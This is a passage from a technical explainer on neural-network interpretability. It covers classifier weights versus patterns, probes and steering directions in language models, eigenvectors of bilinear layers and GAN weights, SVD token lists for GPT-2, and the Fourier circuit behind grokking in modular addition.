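In the simulation, each sensor's covariance with the class label, which can be computed without a classifier, recovered the true map about as well as the patterns did. This suggests that a pattern reflects the data more than the classifier. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) makes the related criticism that a pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions.

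Suppose two input features had identical values throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) would then give identical scores and identical patterns on that data, so the three classifiers would differ only in their weights. On a new example where the features differ, such as (1, 0), their scores would be 1, 0 and 5.

So the weights explain how a score comes about and how it would change if an input changed, while the pattern shows where the signal appears. In the first example, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the score by 1, as its weight of −1 implies. Ablating x₂ leaves s + d, and the correlation between score and signal falls from 1 to 0.71. Both tests correctly show that the classifier depends on x₂, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that x₂ contains the signal.

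### The claim that linear models are interpretable

People often recommend linear models over neural networks as easier to interpret. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that whether they are depends on what "interpretable" means. If it means that we understand the training procedure, he accepts the claim, since training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution. If it means that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, size matters more than linearity, and a small neural network may be easier to work through than a linear model with thousands of inputs.

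Interpretability can also mean that each weight has an intuitive meaning, such as the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. One plausible reason is that vulnerable people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to fall ill, so vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability when those inputs are missing. The weight on vaccination therefore means something different in each model, even though the arithmetic is equally transparent in both.

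Correlated inputs generally cause this problem. The exact copies above are the extreme case, because the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. When two inputs are merely similar, small changes in the training data can still shift a lot of weight from one to the other. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that suppressors refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because a weight still describes exactly how its input affects the score. But the paper is right that a large weight does not necessarily mark an informative input.

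Reducing the number of nonzero weights doesn't help much either, although it makes the list easier to inspect. In the brain simulation, the classifier with many zero weights was still misleading about where the signal was.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Instead of interpreting the weights directly, one can explain a single decision by dividing its score among the inputs:

```
contribution of input j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − baselineⱼ)
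```

The contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, so they depend on which baseline someone chooses.

With the weights (1, −1) again, a signal of 1 and noise of 3 give inputs of (4, 3) and a score of 1. The contributions are 4 and −3 when measured from the average input, (0, 0), so the suppressor seems to count strongly against the decision. They are 1 and 0 when measured from (3, 3), which has the same noise and no signal. Both splits are arithmetically correct, since each adds up to 1.

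The formula for eigenfaces already contains a baseline, the mean face. Another common baseline for pictures is a black image. With a black baseline, every black pixel contributes zero whatever its weight, so an explanation of a classifier that relied on dark hair would attribute none of the result to the darkest hair.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out how many popular explanation methods score an informative input and a suppressor. Several give the suppressor nonzero importance, including SHAP, which averages an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures how much the error rises. In the example above, shuffling x₂ raises the average squared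 error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4, so the suppressor looks half as important as the input with the signal. The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the correlations in the data.

Whether zero is the right answer is disputable. Wilming and colleagues adopt a tentative definition under which an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This definition suits someone looking for signs of a disease, but it would hide a real dependence from someone checking what the classifier relies on. Wilming and colleagues also note that one of the methods recovers the pattern if its reference point is the noise itself, as the baseline (3, 3) was here. But choosing that baseline requires already knowing which part of the input is noise.

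### Probes inside language models

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, for example to predict whether a statement the model has just processed is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This success does not by itself show that the probe's weights are the direction in which the model represents truth, because the distinction between weights and patterns applies here too.

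In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They then copied the activations at single tokens of this reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained a probe to predict this label for each task at each of three layers in each model, making 150 probes. At the layers they focused on, the probes scored a recovering activation higher than a failed one about 84% of the time in Llama and 80% in Qwen.

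For each probe, the researchers compared three directions: its weights, its pattern, and the average recovering state minus the average failed state. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pattern and the difference of averages were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. When the researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

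*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how models handle competing instructions, found an even larger gap between the directions produced by logistic regression and the difference of averages. Both methods separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine between their directions was 0.069.

For Fisher's method, the agreement between pattern and difference of averages is exact, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show. Call the difference of averages Δ, the covariance within the classes S, and the share of examples in one class π. Fisher's weights are S⁻¹Δ, and the covariance of all the activations together is S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

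```
[S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ] S⁻¹Δ = [1 + π(1 − π) ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ] Δ
```

The expression in square brackets on the right is a single number, so the pattern points exactly along Δ. The weights point along S⁻¹Δ, which is tilted away from directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

Sadeghi and Becker then asked which directions are best for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. They tried a range of directions, (S + λI)⁻¹Δ, that runs from a probe at small λ to the difference of averages at large λ, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In three language models, the best probes for truthfulness and positive sentiment ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of averages. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference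 of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of the difference of averages.

But the difference of averages is not always the best direction for changing a response. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and some directions between the two did better, although that advantage mostly shrank or vanished when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. Wichmann and colleagues had found a clearer exception in people. They added their weight images to a face of neutral sex and asked four observers to judge the results. The observers needed about 1.7 times as much of the difference between the average faces to recognize the sex as well as they did with the image from a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups.

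Even a very stable difference may be of little use for controlling a model. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from that question's recovering and failed states, and turned the model's activations towards it before the model answered. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, but the method used labels that depended on knowing the correct answers. When they instead used the average direction for every question in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

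## Eigenvectors of trained weights in a digit classifier, a face generator and GPT-2

Eigenfaces are eigenvectors of the data, so anyone can calculate them from a collection of photographs without a network. The same mathematics, applied to a trained weight matrix, shows which inputs the matrix amplifies most, whether or not the data vary much along those directions. For example, a background wall whose brightness varies between pictures will appear in the eigenfaces, but not in the strong directions of the weight matrix if training has left the weights on those pixels near zero.

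That handles one matrix at a time, but a network's answer usually depends on several, and the nonlinearities between them prevent anyone from multiplying them together. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks whose nonlinearity is itself a multiplication.

### Turning a product into squares

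Instead of passing one weighted sum through a function such as ReLU, each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. Doubling the inputs quadruples the result, so the layer is not linear, and a stack of such layers does not collapse into a single matrix. But if one multiplies out the brackets, every term has the form wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ, which means that a single table contains everything the neuron does:

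```
(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ B x,   where B = w vᵀ
```

The entry in row i and column j of B is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, one can replace each entry and its mirror image across the diagonal by their average without changing the result. This makes B symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. If these are e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

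```
xᵀ B x = λ₁ (e₁ · x)² + λ₂ (e₂ · x)² + …
```

Each term is the squared match between the input and one eigenvector, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their contributions add up. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of its neurons, so adding up the neurons' tables with the same weights gives one table for that output.

The smallest interesting case is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. After averaging, its table is

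```
B  =   0    ½
       ½    0
```

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Scaling them to length 1 gives

```
x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²
```

For the inputs (3, 2), the two terms are 6.25 and 0.25, and their difference is 6. For (3, 0), both terms are 2.25 and cancel. An input can therefore match one eigenvector well and still have no effect on the output, because it matches another with the opposite eigenvalue equally well.

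Squaring also means that an image and its exact negative produce the same result. An eigenvector with light and dark regions gives a large term if the input overlaps mostly with the light regions or mostly with the dark ones, but a small term if it overlaps with both.

### Strokes in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each digit, they calculated the matrix that produces its score and displayed that matrix's eigenvectors as images. When an input image matches an eigenvector, the digit's score rises if the eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative.

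The table for the digit 5 had 512 eigenvalues, almost all close to zero. The largest positive eigenvalue was 0.14 and the largest negative was −0.18. The two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but one responded to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For the digit 4, the strongest negative eigenvector marked the place where an extra stroke would turn the 4 into a 9. On a similar set of clothing pictures, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers.

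Most eigenfaces are much harder to name than these. Part of the reason must be that the researchers chose the distinction in each table beforehand, as with the Fisherface for glasses.

Few of the eigenvectors matter for accuracy, since keeping only a handful for each digit reduced it by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors are also fairly stable across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues retrained networks of the same size from different random starts, these eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was higher in larger networks.

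How readable the eigenvectors are depends on how the network was trained. Without precautions against overfitting, they gave large weights to odd pixels near the edge of the image, a sign that the network had memorized accidental details of its training images. Adding random noise to the images during training removed these spots and left shapes that looked more like digits. The eigenvectors showed this difference more clearly than test accuracy, which was 97.6% without noise, peaked at 98.1%, and was 97.2% with noise about three times as strong as the digit itself.

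Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, pushed more eigenvalues towards zero but barely changed the eigenvectors. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not remove the edge pixels even at high settings. Shifting the training pictures by up to seven pixels split one stroke detector into several, each at a different position. The paper's main text says that noise reduces the number of important eigenvalues, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase.

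The eigenvectors can also explain single decisions. The network classified one badly written 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and slanted stroke matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2, which respond to a curved top and a line at the bottom. A sloppy 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

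### Two tests of the digit eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues ran a stricter test on a puzzle with a known answer. The puzzle's designer had trained a classifier to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image, and "false" otherwise, and had challenged others to work out the rule. Earlier solvers needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the hidden 1. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues reflected quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing.

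The method succeeded, but the task suited it unusually well. A single eigenvector computes a squared match with one picture, and a rule that treats an image and its negative alike is close to that. The method also doesn't work on the network that the original challenge used.

The other test was causal. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network answer wrongly, and Pearce and colleagues built such alterations from the weights alone, without running the network. They needed an image that matched one eigenvector and none of the others in a chosen set. Eigenvectors of the same digit are perpendicular, but those of different digits overlap, so simply adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image could raise several digits' scores at once.

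Suppose, in two dimensions, that the target eigenvector is (1, 0) and another digit's eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). The alteration (1, −0.75) has a weighted sum of 1 with the target and 0 with the other. Its second entry only cancels the overlap between the two eigenvectors, like the suppressor weights of a linear classifier. For the same reason, the alteration for the digit 3 didn't look like a 3, although the target eigenvector did.

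These alterations reduced accuracy much more than the same pixel values in random order, and in many of the errors the network chose the intended digit. In a network trained without noise, altering pixels at the outer edge that fewer than 1% of the images use was enough to cause errors. The odd spots in its eigenvectors were therefore a weakness that someone could exploit.

### A negation circuit in a small language model

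Language models are harder because a middle layer has no outputs as obvious as ten digits, so researchers have to supply the output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split activations into many directions. Sparse autoencoders learn from activations on real text, so the method again depends on data.

Pearce and colleagues' main example comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One feature in its fourth layer, which they call the not-good feature, is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". The feature's table has large weights for pairs in which one input is a negation and the other would otherwise make words like "bad" more likely, though neither kind of input has much effect alone.

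This feature works like the x₁x₂ neuron, on a larger scale. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An input that favours negative words matches both eigenvectors about equally, and the two terms cancel. When a negation is also present, the match with the positive eigenvector grows and the feature becomes active. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on text where it is active. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation, so much of the feature's behaviour is still unexplained. The researchers also say that they picked this example by hand.

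They also checked features more broadly, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million weights. On text where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. But these figures depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer, with the language model's weights unchanged, raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An analyst using the less trained autoencoder would have concluded that the layer was much more complicated than it appeared with the longer-trained one.

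### Networks that do not multiply

A ReLU neuron can't be represented by a table of this kind, because a table gives the same result for an input and its negative, while a ReLU neuron can output a positive number for one and zero for the other. Adding biases to a bilinear layer gives it linear terms, but no choice of biases makes it equal to ReLU.

Most current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first put one of them through a curved function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that these layers have no exact table either. It may be possible to convert an existing model to bilinear layers, although the paper says that anyone who wants them must train a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, and gradually straightened the curved function while training continued. After 400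 million tokens, its prediction error was only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change, and the gap was shrinking.

Performance isn't a strong reason to avoid bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that, in small language models, bilinear layers matched the usual gated layers when trained for the same time but needed about 6% more data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention perform about as well as standard ones.

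Deeper networks are harder to analyze this way. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, a second multiplies them in groups of four, and a third in groups of eight. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the decomposition to several layers, but only in small models, and predicts that the interactions in deeper models will be harder to interpret. Even within one layer, an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. Pearce and colleagues expect that requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular will cause problems when many eigenvalues are large.

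### Directions that turn a generated face

Sometimes the first matrix of an ordinary network is informative enough. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, studied image generators, which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Each generator was trained against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, a method called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

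The first step of such a generator is usually linear and turns the code z into Az + b, where A is a weight matrix and b is a list of biases. Moving the code by a distance α in direction n adds αAn to the result, whatever the original code was. Shen and Zhou looked for the directions of length 1 that make An longest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, or equivalently the input directions of the SVD of A. *OptGAN* (2022) describes the method as almost the same as PCA on the weights and contrasts it with an earlier method that applied PCA to a sample of codes.

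The calculation takes less than a second and needs no pictures, although a person has to look at the edited pictures to name the directions. Some directions turned a generated head to the side, changed its apparent gender or made it smile. In generators that feed the code into every layer, directions from the early layers' matrices rotated a car, those from the middle layers changed its shape, and those from the late layers changed its colour. A direction can change the output a lot without having a recognizable meaning. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions for the early layers of the car generator. They counted ten that obviously changed the picture and ten that had a recognizable meaning.

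To measure the edits on faces, Shen and Zhou trained a separate classifier to score five attributes, then moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction. The pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, almost as much as the 0.53 achieved by a method that learned its directions from labelled pictures. The gender direction changed the gender score by 0.55, but it also changed the age score by 0.46. The gender direction learned from labelled pictures changed the age score by 0.20.

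Shen and Zhou found no direction for glasses. The best candidate has the same figures as the gender direction and changed the glasses score by only 0.09. They attribute this to glasses changing too little of the picture to rank highly. Eigenfaces, which also rank directions by the size of a change, had failed on glasses too. Labels helped only partly, since the labelled method's direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.24 but the gender score by 0.37.

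### Word lists from GPT-2

A direction inside a language model can be represented by a list of words rather than a picture. In 2022, two researchers used such lists to interpret the weights of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They worked mostly with the medium-sized version, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each.

In each head, the value matrix reduces the residual stream to 64 numbers and the output matrix expands them again. There is no nonlinearity between them, so they can be multiplied into one matrix, usually called the OV matrix, which maps what the head reads to what it writes into the residual stream. Its SVD has 64 parts, and each part writes along one direction. The researchers multiplied each direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens.

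Many of the lists had obvious themes, whereas random matrices produced none. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had directions for rain, dogs and hunting. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so each direction has two lists, one for each end. These were sometimes opposites, such as fire and ice. The strongest direction was usually uninformative and listed very common or very rare tokens.

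The method also worked on the matrices of the MLPs. The researchers read the lists of top tokens for the 40 strongest directions of each MLP's input matrix, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Few directions passed in the first five layers, but the researchers estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 did in later layers.

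They then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. The share of directions judged interpretable rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. But GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. When they judged directions by hand, they found the weaker ones less interpretable, whereas GPT-3 found about the same share interpretable at every strength.

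In one small experiment, the researchers removed the "fire" direction from its head and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell more than when they removed other directions from the same head, and it rose when they removed the "ice" direction. But removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers do similar work.

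### What the lists leave out

A direction's token list shows what it would do if it went straight to the output. In the model, later attention heads and MLPs process the direction first and may transform it, in ways that depend on the rest of the text because these components are nonlinear. That may be part of why lists from early layers look worse. It also makes the method a poor fit for the query and key matrices, which determine what a head attends to rather than what it outputs, and the researchers had no success with them. A direction for "the previous word" would be useful in these matrices, but its token list would look like nonsense.

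The share of readable lists is also weak evidence that the model uses those directions as units. An old technique for searching documents applies SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document, and it also produces themed lists. In both cases, words that occur together end up in the same list.

Then there is the requirement that the parts be perpendicular. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms. One computes 5x₁ and writes it to the first output, and the other computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and writes it to the second:

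```
M  =   5   0
       3   4
```

The mechanisms read the directions (1, 0) and (3, 4), which are not perpendicular. The SVD gives the input directions (2, 1) and (1, −2), and each of its parts writes to both outputs. Both parts are mathematically correct, but neither is one of the mechanisms, because (2, 1) lies halfway between the mechanisms' directions and (1, −2) is the difference between them.

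*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes this objection more generally. SVD can find interpretable structure, but it cannot identify mechanisms in superposition. It also treats each layer separately, although a mechanism may span several. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), therefore allow more rank-one parts than the matrix has dimensions.

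PCA on a language model's activations has the same weakness. Barez and colleagues report that it did worse than most simple alternatives in a recent benchmark of concept detection and steering, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such techniques are no longer the main way to decompose language models. Researchers still use word lists from singular vectors to examine individual attention heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies them to GPT-2 and to Pythia, an open family of models made for research.

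### Singular vectors with a job

Later researchers made more progress by testing what a singular direction does. A common test sentence is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and keep a later name-copying head from copying it to the output.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked whether this connection is visible in the weights. Multiplying the matrices of two heads shows how much of the earlier head's output reaches the later one. For whole heads, the result was mostly noise. When they split the earlier head's OV matrix into its singular parts, one part often stood out. In one head, it was five standard deviations above the average. Removing only that part usually reduced the later head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

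Merullo and colleagues found that the direction encoded position. By scaling it up or down, they could make the later head avoid the first name or the second, whatever the names were, so a list of words would not have revealed its role. They then gave the model a list of objects, repeated the list with one object missing and asked for the missing one. For lists of three, setting three such directions according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows what the directions control, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing the answer. The researchers also relied on years of earlier work on GPT-2 to know which heads to compare.

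A single head can contain several of these functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined a head that helps to copy the right name. Its strongest direction mostly marks the first token of the text. Weaker directions deal with names. The 7th strongest separates names from actions such as "went" and "gave", and the 28th responds to names, often more at their first mention.

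Ahmad and colleagues also searched the whole smallest version of GPT-2 for the directions necessary for each of three tasks. They kept those directions and replaced the activations along the others with activations from an altered sentence. On the John and Mary task, keeping 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", keeping 3% reproduced the model's answer 86% of the time. On a task about which number is greater, keeping 5% reproduced it only 33% of the time. This last result hardly supports their view that the other directions could be removed with minimal impact. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the model's own subroutines.

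Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, supply part of one. They consider the product of a head's query and key matrices and suppose that the head should respond when one token contains feature x and another contains feature y. They prove that training then leads to a rank-one matrix with the singular vectors

```
u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x        v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y
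```

where Σ_X and Σ_Y record how the features of the two tokens are spread over the available directions. This is the same tilt that separates a classifier's weights from its pattern. If the features are spread evenly, the tilt disappears and the singular vectors point exactly along x and y. If they aren't, multiplying by Σ_X partly restores the match.

With several pairs of features, the singular vectors can match them all only if the features are nearly perpendicular. In simulations where the features could also change during training, the features that the head used became perpendicular to the others, because that reduced interference. So training may produce perpendicular directions in some parts of a network, and the two-mechanism matrix above may be less typical there.

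Nobody can observe the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, only a few of them should account for a head's attention to a given token. In Pythia, one to four were typically enough for heads involved in the John and Mary task, and the number fell during training. Rotating the singular vectors at random, while keeping their strengths, removed the effect. Some of the most important directions were among the weakest in the matrix, so a researcher who examines only the strongest directions would miss them.

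The proof covers one head with one pair of features, and in most of the simulations the head had no more features than dimensions. When Franco and colleagues used more features than dimensions, some features had to share directions, but most singular vectors still matched a single feature.

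## A small network that adds numbers, and whose matrices were read almost completely

The SVD orders a matrix's directions by strength, regardless of the network's task. Someone who knows the mathematics of the task can choose a basis that suits it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

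The network has more than 200,000 learned numbers. An embedding matrix turns each of the 113 possible inputs into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads process these lists, followed by an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons and an unembedding matrix that scores the 113 possible answers.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain it.

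### Waves in the embedding matrix

The embedding matrix looks like noise when read entry by entry. Each of its 128 coordinates gives a list of 113 numbers, one for each input, and any such list can be written as a sum of 113 waves: a constant, plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 inputs. Because there are as many waves as numbers in the list, describing the list by the size of each wave loses no information. This is a change of basis, to the Fourier basis.

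A clock with 12 hours shows how much this can simplify a list:

```
1  −0.87  0.5  0  −0.5  0.87  −1  0.87  −0.5  0  0.5  −0.87
```

These numbers look irregular, but they are values of a cosine that completes five cycles in 12 steps. In the Fourier basis, the list has a single nonzero entry.

For each frequency, Nanda and colleagues measured the combined size of its waves over all 128 coordinates. Rotating the residual stream's axes, which are arbitrary, would not change this total. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a substantial size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a theoretical study of a similar two-layer network, the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

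### Adding by turning

Each frequency assigns every number an angle. At frequency 1 on the 12-hour clock, an hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The embedding represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
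sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1
```

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which stands for 3. Going from 15 to 3 takes no extra step, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees have the same cosine and sine.

The network then scores each candidate answer c, whose angle is C, by how well it matches:

```
cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(2π(7 + 8 − c)/12)
```

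The score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9. A matrix can do this last step because it is a weighted sum of the two numbers from the step before, but the products in the middle step need something nonlinear.

With only one frequency, the margin on the larger clock would be very narrow, since the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin. If the 12-hour clock also uses frequency 5, the score for 3 rises to 2, the scores for 2 and 4 fall to 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, score only 1. The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows no faster than the logarithm of the clock's size. The number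 of frequencies in the networks they trained followed the same pattern.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues started their checks at the output. They multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get one table that maps 512 neurons to 113 scores. If the explanation is right, this table should need only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A table built from those ten directions differed from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. The neurons' activations along these directions should also be waves in a + b, and such waves accounted for 93–98% of the activations' variance.

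They then fitted the scores of all candidates for all pairs, about 1.4 million numbers, with one formula:

```
score of c ≈ Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),   k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

Only the five strengths α_k were free to vary, and the formula explained 95% of the variance.

The stricter tests changed the network and measured its loss, which rises as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. A network that treated all 113 answers as equally likely would have a loss of 4.73.

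| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient, which makes this an unusually strong causal account, in the sense used for circuits in language models.

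The improvements in the table have no practical importance, since the network was already almost certain of every answer. But they show that the formula describes a slightly better network than the real one. The formula doesn't explain the remaining 5% of the variance, which seems to come from something left over that makes the network slightly worse.

The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and again with only those removed. The mechanism started to form after about 1,400 passes, about 8,000 passes before the sudden improvement, which came when weight decay cleared away the memorized answers.

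*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues never showed how the MLP produces the numbers that their algorithm requires. They had found that 433 of the 512 neurons roughly follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. This establishes what the neurons compute, but not how a weighted sum followed by ReLU approximates a product.

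### Why this matrix gave way

The task was small enough for the researchers to run the network on every possible input, so they could not miss a rare case. The mathematics was also well known. Fourier waves are the standard tool for anything cyclic, so they were a natural basis to try.

Earlier researchers missed the pattern in similar networks trained to multiply modulo a prime because their guess about its form was slightly off. They concluded that the networks use every frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found the pattern by first reordering the numbers.

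Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their logarithms to get 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7, the same as 12. The powers of 3 also cover every nonzero number modulo 113. Listing the numbers in that order turns the multiplication table into an addition table for a clock with 112 hours.

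When the numbers were in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its variation at a single frequency. In the new order, there were four key frequencies, and 496 of the neurons exceeded 85%. The weights were identical in both analyses. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of the networks trained from different random starts, but reports no ablations, so the evidence is weaker than it is for addition.

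*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical study, describes another reasonable guess that proved wrong, this time about a larger model. Researchers expected Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, to add months, weekdays and hours using its special representations of each, but found that it uses decimal machinery that handles any kind of addition.

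### Two algorithms, or one

Even for modular addition, an explanation of how one network works may not hold for another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm Nanda had found the Clock, and found that a transformer with its attention fixed at a constant value used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

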